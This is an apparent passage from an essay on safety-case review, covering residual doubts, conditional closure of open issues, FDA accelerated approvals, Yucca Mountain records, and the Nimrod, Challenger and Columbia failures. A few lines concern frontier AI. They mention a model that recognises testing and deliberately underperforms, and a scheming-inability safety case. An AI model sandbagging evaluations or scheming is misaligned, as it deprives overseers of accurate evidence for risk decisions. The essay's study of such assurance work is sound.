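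Anyone who suspects a problem attaches a doubt to the relevant claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. From then on, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top claim that the system is safe. Someone must then sharpen the suspicion into a specific defeater and investigate it. The investigation can end in three ways:

- The defeater turns out to be wrong. The team records why, and the original claim stands again.
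- The defeater is right and it matters. The team must change the argument, and perhaps the system.
- The defeater is right but the flaw is insignificant. The team may accept it as a residual doubt.

Even a correct defeater usually shows only that a claim is unsupported, not that it is false. For instance, a lack of tests on old cladding does not show that the cladding will break.

Under these rules, a promise of evidence does not remove a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case to refer to a separate supporting argument that has not yet been developed, which is the closest the method comes to conditional closure. But by the final assessment, the team must have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

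Before accepting a doubt as minor, the team has to consider how likely they are to be wrong about it and what the worst consequences would be if they were. The combined risk must fall below a set threshold. This test is stricter than asking how likely the flaw is to cause harm, because engineers who put the chance of harm close to zero might still admit a 1 in 100 chance that they have misjudged the flaw.

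Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to withstand the failure of one sensor. Experience may show that this is enough, but two could still fail. They sort such doubts into four levels.

| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold by itself | No |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the group is manageable |
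| Manageable | The number and combined severity of a group of minor doubts stay below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold together | Yes |

Their example of a minor doubt comes from software that searches code for errors. When the software cannot decide whether something is an error, a person has to check, and people make mistakes. They write of these checks that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

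The number of accepted doubts matters because small risks can add up. Suppose a team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong about each doubt it accepts. The chance of being badly wrong about at least one cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 1 per cent for ten doubts and 10 per cent for 100. If the errors are independent, the chance for 100 doubts is about 9.5 per cent. A team that assessed each doubt separately could miss this increase, because the chance for each doubt would still be 1 in 1,000.

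Doubts can also share a cause. Suppose harm can occur only if two safeguards both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Both will fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 100 if the same underlying problem disables both. In the second case, a reviewer who accepted the doubt about each safeguard because the other would compensate would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 100.

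Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed several methods for comparing the strength of whole cases, including adding up doubts. In an August 2025 note, they stopped recommending those methods for general use because they had developed more precise ones that account for why the smaller claims support the larger one. Adding the chances of error still gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one mistake, but it can't measure how much harm several mistakes would do together.

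Accepted doubts are harder to count for AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for doubts about a system's surroundings, which the developer does not control, and suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage these doubts. A single wrong assumption about how people will use a model could undermine several parts of its safety case.

Whether a doubt is small also depends on who would bear the loss. RobotCorp's team wanted to keep losses from faulty AI-written code below $10 million. Google DeepMind's safety case for the underlying model addressed "severe harm", which outside reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. A flaw that might cost $50 million would be minor by the developer's standard but five times the customer's limit.

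The most common misuse of the label "residual" is to apply it to a defeater because nobody knows how to deal with it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for instance, criticises the developer for not quantifying its remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. A team can also make its case look well tested by filling it with defeaters that are easy to refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each defeater, with the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind those reasons and the harm it could do to the argument. A reviewer could then check whether the team had dismissed the difficult doubts as carefully as the easy ones.

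### Whether decision-makers understand what they accept

A risk owner can formally accept a doubt without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely because people make decisions about frontier AI under time pressure and increasingly use AI to produce the supporting documents. A safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, but an AI-written case can look coherent even when no person understands it.

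They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement, set out as a small safety case, whose main claim is that he or she understands enough to make this decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and why it was framed that way. The decision-maker should be able to explain each of these, trace the reasoning, predict the effect of a change, raise objections and say what would have to be revised. The exercises they suggest include defending the case without AI assistance and responding to a plausible but logically flawed automated argument. A decision-maker who relies on a specialist's understanding has to say so in the statement and justify that trust.

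The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, the decision-maker records how much they understand and whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive might not know how an evaluation works internally and might decide that only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption she does not understand, she must learn more, find good reason to trust someone who does understand it, or decline to decide.

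The weakness of this list is that people who do not understand something are badly placed to judge whether it matters. How an evaluation works matters a great deal if the model can recognise that it is being tested and underperform, but an executive who has seen only the score might not think to ask about that. The list would be more useful if a specialist independently judged which gaps affected the decision.

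The evidence for the method is limited so far. Four people tried it over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. Writing the statements forced them to acknowledge gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the underlying analysis. That is encouraging, but they designed the tests of understanding without taking them. They also did not analyze residual risk for RobotCorp, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the method helps people decide which doubts to accept.

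Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify a long chain of trust. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Even if every link is reasonable, the person who accepts the risk might be unable to describe it.

### Hard cases

The distinctions are harder to apply when a decision comes with a promise of more work but does not depend on it. Suppose the coding agent's developer promises only 200 more test tasks instead of the 2,397 it needs. Even if all 200 were clean, the developer would have 798 clean tasks, enough to support a limit of only about 1 in 266 when the target is 1 in 1,000. The promised tests might reveal a failure, but they could not establish the claim. A reviewer who allows unrestricted use on this basis has accepted the doubt, even if the issue register lists a conditional closure with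 an owner and a date.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it promised to keep evaluating the model's weapons-related capabilities and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out not to have crossed the threshold for them. This was still a conservative assumption, because the protections would stay in place if the evaluation never finished. If Anthropic had released the model under ASL-2 and promised to finish the evaluation later, it would have relied on a conditional closure.

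An arrangement can also change category over time. While the three-year limit on reactor fuel applies, the laboratory testing older cladding could miss its deadline without adding to the danger. If the regulator allows the fuel to stay for a fourth year because it expects the results soon, safety begins to depend on the promised results. The extension has then replaced a restriction with a conditional closure, even if it looks like a small administrative favour.

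OpenAI's release of Astra is difficult to classify because the company combined several approaches. It rated the model cautiously and then confirmed the rating. It also limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, at first to a small group of testers. That restriction depends on the safeguards, because anyone who can trick the public version into doing the same work can bypass it. Two days before the release, OpenAI was still running new red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses. Its announcement does not specify any result that would have delayed the launch. If a bad enough result would have delayed it, OpenAI was treating the safeguards as conditionally closed, with the launch as the hold point. Otherwise, it had already accepted whatever doubt the red-teaming was meant to resolve.

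## Tracking outstanding information until it arrives

Promised information can take years to arrive. By then, the engineers who promised it may have left, the design may have changed, and the reviewer may have forgotten why the question mattered. Reviewers therefore keep an issue register, which records each issue's status, owner, outstanding information, due date and earlier decisions.

### How a register works

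The most important rules cover changes of status. A simple scheme, invented for illustration, might look like this.

| Status | What it means | Who may set it | What they must attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The case does not answer the question | Any reviewer | The question and the reason for asking it |
| Conditionally closed | The applicant has promised the missing information | The lead reviewer | The agreed terms, including the closure criterion |
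| Received | The information has arrived, but nobody has judged it | The applicant or the register's keeper | The report itself |
| Closed | The result meets the criterion | The lead reviewer and a second specialist | A written review of the report |
| No longer relevant | A change has removed the question | The lead reviewer | What changed, and a check of whatever replaced it |
| Transferred | Another issue now covers the question | The owners of both issues | A link in each direction |

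Under this scheme, an issue can't go straight from conditionally closed to closed. The applicant may record that a report has arrived, but only reviewers may decide whether it settles the issue. If the report is incomplete, the issue goes back to conditionally closed with a list of what is missing. If the result is bad, the issue reopens.

"Overdue" works better as a flag than as a status, because a report can be both late and under review. The register should calculate lateness from the original due date, even when the reviewer grants an extension. Otherwise, an applicant who has moved a deadline four times will seem to be on schedule.

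The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses similar categories for studies that companies must complete after it approves a drug. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* gives the January 2024 status of 52 studies meant to confirm that drugs worked. Companies had fulfilled the requirements for 26 studies and submitted a final report on one more. Seven studies were on schedule, five were behind and seven had not started. The FDA had released companies from the other six because the studies were no longer feasible or would not produce useful data.

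Releasing someone from an obligation to provide information leaves the question unanswered, so a release needs a separate status from fulfillment. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, which compared American and European cancer approvals, found five cases in which the FDA had released a manufacturer from its obligation and so considered the obligation fulfilled on time.

The register also needs rules for reopening closed issues. An issue may need to be reopened because of new evidence, a design change, or the reopening of another issue that its closure relied on. The last reason is easier to overlook, so the register should link issues that depend on each other. At Yucca Mountain, for example, one of the criticality agreements relied on the analysis supplied for another.

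### How the NRC emptied an old register

Between 1989 and 1995, NRC staff entered 357 questions, comments and objections about Yucca Mountain in a tracking system. They then reorganised their work around the nine key technical issues and kept the old system only until they could close everything in it. NRC's *Open Item Tracking System Final Report* (2002) lists every item as closed and gives a reason for each.

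Staff closed items in three ways. One was for items they had already resolved in letters to DOE or at public meetings. Many of these entries cite only a page or the date of a letter, so a reader has to find that document to learn the answer.

Changes in the project had made other items irrelevant. A comment about the drainage capacity of shafts, for example, no longer applied because DOE had changed its design. But some questions were closed only because DOE had already gone ahead with the work they were about. Staff had questioned why drilling would start before anyone had approved the integrated study plans for it. The closing entry for this item in the register is "This question is moot. Drilling is complete." Staff could still have asked whether DOE had lost any useful data by starting early.

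The stated reason for closing a similar entry, on the control of blasting, is that blasting "is the" proposed construction method. Another entry was closed because DOE did not plan to blast, so the writer probably left out the word "not". As printed, the reason supports keeping the item open, and the final report still contains the mistake.

The third route was to absorb an item into a newer issue or agreement. The introduction says that staff did this with "a few" unresolved items, but about 50 entries use the word "subsumed". Both may be right, since staff may already have answered some of the 50. The bigger problem is that staff closed the old tracking system while the newer one was still under development, and many entries say only that the item moved to a large status report, without giving a section number.

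At least one question seems to have been lost. Staff had asked how DOE would calibrate and validate its surface water models. According to the register, the question was merged into the integrated status report, and it had also appeared in the original version of an earlier groundwater report but was "missing in rev. 2". The item is still marked closed. The integrated report may have dealt with it, but the entry lists no section, agreement or owner that would let a reader check.

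When an older issue is absorbed into a newer one, its question can be lost even without a clerical error. The newer issue is usually broader and has its own closure criterion, which the applicant may meet without answering the older question. The safest rule is to keep the old issue open until the new one closes and someone has confirmed that the answer covers both.

NRC staff came close to this rule with a later group of 49 comments on DOE's analyses. In September 2001, DOE agreed to answer each comment in its documents for other agreements. In a 2003 letter, staff marked an agreement and one comment complete but listed two other comments as "not received". DOE sent what it called its final response in August 2004. For 12 of the 49 comments, staff could not tell from that response where DOE had supplied the information, so DOE sent a revised version a month later. NRC's *Office of Nuclear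 Material Safety and Safeguards Review* then closed 29 comments, citing the review of each answer. Staff had not finished reviewing the rest.

One of the 29 shows how to properly close a question that has become irrelevant. DOE had estimated the chance of faulty heat treatment in a container's final weld at about 1 in 45,000. The estimate assumed that a laboratory check would catch 99 per cent of errors, but staff doubted that such a check was possible on the final weld. Without it, the chance could be up to 100 times higher, or about 1 in 450. DOE then replaced the heat treatment with a low-temperature method of compressing the weld's surface. Staff agreed that the comment was moot. They also considered whether the new method could make the metal brittle, and concluded that the temperature was too low for that.

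### How often promised evidence arrives

The record is much better measured for medicines than for nuclear licensing. In 1992 the FDA began granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can obtain it with evidence from a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. This is a form of conditional closure in which patients take the drug while the question is unsettled.

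HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, covers the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them. Thirty-five of those 104 had at least one trial past its original due date, including four that were between five and nearly 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs covered by these 35 approvals.

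The inspector general's figure of about one in three leaves out trials that finished late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) includes them, covering 177 trial requirements for approvals from January 2012 to July 2021. By September 2021, companies had completed or should have completed 100 of these, and 54 of the 100 were late. Companies had eventually fulfilled 27 of the late requirements, typically about a year after the deadline, and had withdrawn the drug's approved use in three cases. The other 24 were still incomplete, with a median delay of 1.8 years so far. The 54 per cent rate is more relevant to a reviewer deciding whether to rely on a promise, because a trial that finished late still left patients without an answer after the agreed date.

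Information that arrives by its deadline can still take years. The FDA's deadlines allowed a median of 3.5 years and ranged from weeks to 14 years. The deadline for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was nine years, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*.

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had been converted to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were unresolved. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. These medians leave out the unresolved cases, so they probably understate the usual wait.

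Conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a trial already under way has less left to do. Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs with a high clinical benefit in the confirmatory trial converted faster, in 2.3 years compared with 3.9 for the others. They suggest treating a delay as a warning about the drug. The difference may arise only because large benefits show up sooner in a trial, but a long wait would still be a reason to expect a smaller benefit.

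Regulators reply that companies are not always to blame. At a workshop described in *Towards a coordinated approach for managing accelerated patient access*, they pointed out that patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them an inferior treatment. Approval can thus make the promised evidence harder to collect, which is a strong reason to start the trial before approval.

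Even when evidence arrives, it may not show what patients hoped for. Becker's Hospital Review summarised a *JAMA* study that included 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted about 63 per cent to full approval, but only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so it had converted some without evidence of longer life or better quality of life.

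### Makena

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had previously given birth too early. It was the only drug approved for that purpose in the United States. The required trial did not show a benefit, and in 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug, according to MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. An FDA committee recommended withdrawal that month, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

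AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* notes that the withdrawal took two and a half years, more than four times as long as the 207 days the FDA took to review the successful application. The process included petitions, appeals and requests for extensions. The FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) also ended the approval of eight generic applications. Doctors could prescribe the drug throughout the dispute, and some stock was still in circulation when it ended.

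The manufacturer, Covis Pharma, had repeatedly tried to keep Makena on the market while it ran more studies, according to Fortune (2023). It was in effect asking the FDA to replace a failed conditional closure with a new one. The request was easy to sympathize with because there was no alternative treatment. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, called it "tragic" that researchers had not found an effective one. But the case for relying on a promise was weaker than in 2011, because the confirmatory trial had not shown a benefit. A reviewer should require better grounds for accepting a second promise than for accepting the first.

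### What happens if nobody acts

An American accelerated approval stands until the FDA or the company ends it. The European Union introduced its conditional marketing authorisation in 2006. Each authorisation lapses after one year unless the authorities renew it, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains.

*A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four conditions that applicants for a conditional authorisation must meet. The medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks on the existing evidence, and it must address an unmet medical need. The company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the medicine now must exceed the risk of not yet having those data. The authorities give the company "specific obligations" with due dates, and once it has fulfilled them it can obtain a standard authorisation.

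Expiry by default has worked less well in practice than in theory. It should favour the regulator, because a company that has to ask for renewal every year has a reason to deliver its evidence, and delay no longer keeps the product on sale automatically. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont et al., 2026) followed 26 cancer medicines until March 2025. The table compares them with the American cancer approvals and with a count of all American accelerated approvals from *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme.

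| Group | Number | Converted (per cent) | Withdrawn (per cent) | Unresolved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer approvals, 1992–2022 | 166 | 61 | 18 | 20 |
| All US accelerated approvals, 1992–2024 | 344 | 55 | 13 | 32 |
| EU cancer medicines, 2017–2022 | 26 | 38 | 8 | 54 |

The European medicines are newer, so a larger share of them should be unresolved. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues estimated a median of about 4.5 years to conversion or withdrawal, using a method that allows for unfinished cases. Still, four of the 14 medicines with a conditional authorisation had passed their last due date. One of them, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, was three years past it. The company may have delivered its evidence on time and been waiting for a decision, but either way the authorisation continued after the due date.

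Only one of the 26, the multiple myeloma treatment belantamab mafodotin, lost its authorisation because the regulator recommended against renewal. It left the market 3.3 years after it was authorised, compared with 12 years for Makena, but one case from each system is too little evidence to judge how much the default mattered.

An older comparison, *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, also gives little reason to think that expiry makes companies meet their obligations on time. It looked at cancer approvals with outstanding obligations in December 2018. In Europe, companies had met every obligation for half of the approvals, but only one of these on time, and the other half were all behind schedule. In the United States, five of 17 approvals had met every obligation on time and eight had done so late. The American figures look better partly because of the releases,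 and both sets include some regular approvals as well as conditional ones.

This is probably because refusing to renew a drug is almost as hard as withdrawing it. Patients depend on it either way, and the regulator can always grant one more year. Annual renewal at least makes someone check what evidence is still missing and decide whether to renew. The equivalent in an issue register is a conditional closure that reopens on its due date. Any restriction then returns automatically unless the reviewer gives a written reason for an extension. This works best when the restriction is tolerable. If it would shut down a power station or take away a patient's only treatment, the reviewer will be under pressure to extend.

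### The American reform of 2022

In December 2022 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers without changing the default. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions*, the FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. By the date of approval, it must also set the study's conditions, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every 180 days, and the FDA must publish this information in a searchable form.

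The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. According to RAPS, a regulatory news service, the FDA can use it if a company fails to meet its study requirements, the trial shows no benefit, other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company promotes the drug with false or misleading information. The FDA has used the procedure to withdraw Pepaxto, a myeloma drug that was the subject of a safety alert in July 2021.

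Early figures on trial starts are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect*, 10 of 11 new drugs with accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory study under way or completed. However, 79 per cent of the converted cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied had a trial running at approval, and most of those approvals predate the law. With only 11 drugs, the difference could easily be chance. The difference also depends on what counts as "under way", which the FDA tried to clarify in draft guidance in January 2025.

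Friends of Cancer Research found that the times to conversion and to withdrawal have both fallen. The decline began before the reform, and some of it may not be real, because recent approvals with slower trials are still unresolved and so aren't yet counted. At the end of 2024, 110 approvals were unresolved, 23 of them more than five years old.

It is too early to say whether the reform has made trials finish on time. If the FDA still allows about 3.5 years, typical deadlines for drugs approved in 2023 fall between mid-2026 and mid-2027. If a company misses its deadline, the drug stays approved until the FDA starts and completes the new procedure.

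## Issues closed on record but not in fact

The FDA's records at least list a late confirmatory drug trial as late. Treating an unresolved question as settled in a review is more dangerous, because people stop looking for the answer. Official inquiries documented versions of this failure in three fatal accidents: the losses of the US space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Engineers had already recorded the hazard in all three cases, unlike at Fermi 1, where nobody had raised the loose plate as a question.

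### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

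BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser. According to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which covered a catastrophic fire around the hot-air duct, was both. The two groups therefore overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to conclude that 70 per cent of the hazards were unfinished.

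At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

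The people who accepted the case seem to have believed that someone had dealt with the serious hazards. George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if they had known in 2004 what they knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. He thought budget cuts and constant reorganisation had distracted Baber and a colleague from the safety case, and that this partly explained but did not excuse their failures.

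The acceptance step failed. The hazard log already listed H73 as "Open", so the project team only had to compare the log with what BAE told them. A count of hazards by status, presented at the start of the handover, would have shown that the work was unfinished. Someone would then have had to read the open entries, starting with those that could destroy the aircraft.

Safety cases often make this mistake easy. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about diagrams containing the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log. A reviewer who doesn't follow the reference has checked only that the claim exists. Military audits had the same weakness because they tended to examine the process rather than the substance of the safety case. No one had involved the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss,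 the Nimrod's home base, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

BAE said in response to the inquiry that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But whatever started the fire, H73 was still open when the project team accepted the case as complete.

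### The Challenger launch constraint

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring as backup. The joints between the main segments were called field joints, and another joint held the nozzle. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract.

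In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed, according to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the 0.090 inches that engineers had calculated as the maximum erosion for a ring that sealed. The secondary O-ring held, but the gas had damaged it too.

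Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, and the center's problem assessment committee responded by imposing a "launch constraint". Under a 1980 Marshall letter, an open problem that could kill people or destroy the vehicle was a constraint until engineers had stopped it from recurring or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. On paper, this was a hold point before every launch, with a fairly clear closure criterion.

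Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the pre-launch review and checking that it was within NASA's experience and that the earlier analysis still held. This test was much weaker than the one in the letter because it allowed the problem to happen again within those limits, while the letter required engineers to show that it would not.

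Six shuttle missions flew under waivers before Challenger's last launch, and on five of them the nozzle joints again showed erosion or other signs of hot gas. Mulloy's technical argument for continuing was that the ring in the April flight had never been able to seal, and that a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch had missed the defect because putty in the joint masked it. A check at 200 pounds would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring, but the holes it blew also gave hot gas a path to the rings. As NASA raised the pressure of the nozzle check from 50 to 100 and then to 200, the share of flights with nozzle O-ring damage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. The stronger check may have made a completely failed primary ring less likely, but it did not meet the criterion for lifting the constraint.

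The O-ring problem was then removed from the list of open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recalled hearing in December 1985 that Marshall's engineering director wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. The director had said in September that the seals needed priority attention, so he may only have wanted to clear a backlog. On 10 December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problems, including the one with the launch constraint, in a letter that also said the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. Russell told the Commission's chairman that he had tried to close a problem he was still working to fix "because I was asked to do it."

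On 23 January 1986, Marshall's staff wrote in the problem reports that the "problem is considered closed". Challenger launched five days later. A field joint in the right booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that the entry was a mistake. They had rejected Thiokol's request, but the staff who ran the tracking system had recorded a closure while the letter was still under review. A quality representative normally pointed out open problems at each pre-launch review. This time he didn't mention the O-rings, because the system listed the problem as closed.

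Mulloy knew that the problem was open, but the false entry removed a prompt that might have made others ask about it. NASA's more senior managers apparently did not know the launch constraint existed, although NASA's rules required Marshall to tell them.

Requiring evidence for each closure would have easily caught the error. Russell told the Commission that Thiokol and NASA normally closed a problem after someone had taken corrective action and verified that it worked. A second person looking for that evidence would have found a letter that proposed closing the problem while admitting it was unresolved.

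A correct entry might not have prevented the Challenger accident. Mulloy had already waived the constraint six times, and it applied to the nozzle joint, whereas a field joint failed. Marshall tracked field-joint erosion in a separate record, where the problem had been listed since March 1984 as "not a constraint to future launches". That conclusion relied on a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion, slightly more than the calculated maximum of 0.090.

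Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had made much the same point in July 1985, when he warned his managers that if what happened in the nozzle joint happened in a field joint, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball". Linking the two records would have put his warning in front of the people approving launches.

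### The Columbia foam action

The space shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and pieces often broke off during launch. On 7 October 2002, a piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off Atlantis's tank and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. The piece came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam near the struts that connected the tank to the shuttle.

NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that NASA would then have had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew. The programme's control board, chaired by shuttle manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned an "action", which required the team responsible for the tank to find the root cause and propose a correction by 5 December.

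But the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, 25 days before the deadline. NASA later moved the deadline until after the planned return of the following flight, which was Columbia's last.

The action was correctly listed as open, with an owner, a task and a date. The failure was setting a date unrelated to when the astronauts would be exposed to the risk. Anyone who compared the date with the launch schedule could have seen this. NASA also made no change to the tanks in the meantime, so the action did nothing to protect either crew.

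Managers accepted this because they did not think foam could seriously damage a shuttle. The Return to Flight Task Group, which assessed NASA's recovery from the accident, identified two widely shared but mistaken assumptions: that air would carry loose foam around the front edge of the wing, and that foam could not hit hard enough to puncture the wing's protective panels.

On 31 October 2002, managers met to decide whether the November flight could go ahead. The tank manager told them that foam had never been a safety problem and that the design of the ramp had not changed. The Board found that the design had changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the foam loss would not recur. The Board later counted seven foam losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, on the 72 flights with good enough pictures, a rate of about 10 per cent.

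At the end of the meeting, managers changed the description of foam loss from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk", which sounds more cautious. NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the threat to be known, understood and unlikely to recur. But nobody had established why the foam came off, and the action that managers had assigned to find out was still open. They therefore accepted the risk without the understanding that the definition required.

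The documents for Columbia's pre-launch review did not mention the October foam loss. NASA's rules required a discussion of unresolved anomalies but not of unresolved actions. On 16 January 2003, foam from the left ramp struck Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

Labeling the October foam loss an anomaly might not have prevented this. NASA had closed a 1983 foam anomaly after repairing the damaged tiles, without correcting the cause of the foam loss. In 1992 it closed another foam anomaly two days before the next flight by calling the damage an accepted risk. Still, with the label, managers would have had to discuss the October loss before Columbia launched. The Board thought such a discussion might have led them to investigate more aggressively when foam hit Columbia.

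### Four kinds of fault

These accidents involved several different faults, and each needs its own check.

| Fault | Clearest example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an open item as closed | The Nimrod handover and the Challenger entry of 23 January | Trace every closure to the evidence for it |
| A waiver becomes routine | The six O-ring waivers before Challenger's last flight | Count the waivers and compare each reason with the closure criterion |
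| The deadline comes after the exposure | The foam action | Compare the due date with the date the risk begins |
| The reviewer lacks independence | Mulloy's power to waive a constraint on his own project | Ask what the reviewer would lose by refusing |

A more accurate register would have corrected only the first fault, which took a different form in each case. The individual entries for the Nimrod were right but the impression given at the meeting was wrong, so a count of open hazards would have been enough. The Challenger entry was itself wrong, so a count would have included the same error, and only a check of the underlying evidence could have found it.

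Routine waivers are harder to deal with because the first one may be reasonable. They become a problem when the main reason for the next waiver is that the last flight came back. A Commission member suggested to Mulloy that NASA had raised the amount of erosion it considered acceptable as the damage got worse, and Mulloy agreed. A waiver should therefore expire after one use, and the next one should require a new justification, such as a test result or a design change. Requiring more senior approval for a third or fourth waiver would also help. At NASA, senior managers would then have learned that the constraint existed.

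The deadline fault is the easiest to prevent. The register can reject any due date later than the start of the activity that depends on the answer, unless a reviewer explains in writing why the activity is safe without it. If the deadline moves, the activity should move too. NASA moved the deadline but not the activity, which the Board attributed partly to pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

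**Independence on paper**

Mulloy was responsible both for having the boosters ready to launch and for deciding whether a problem with them should prevent a launch. This was a conflict of interest, however honest he was. Dittemore was in a similar position, since treating the foam loss as an anomaly could have delayed his own programme.

The Nimrod project had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it shared responsibility for the failed safety case, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Separate ownership therefore isn't enough, because an adviser also has to read the evidence and be willing to refuse a signature. Supervision within the ministry had weakened as well. *The Nimrod Review*'s chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* reports that Baber felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior airworthiness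 oversight above him. In 1998, a review team had warned that the ageing Nimrods needed "highly attentive management", but officials dismissed its concerns as crew-room comment.

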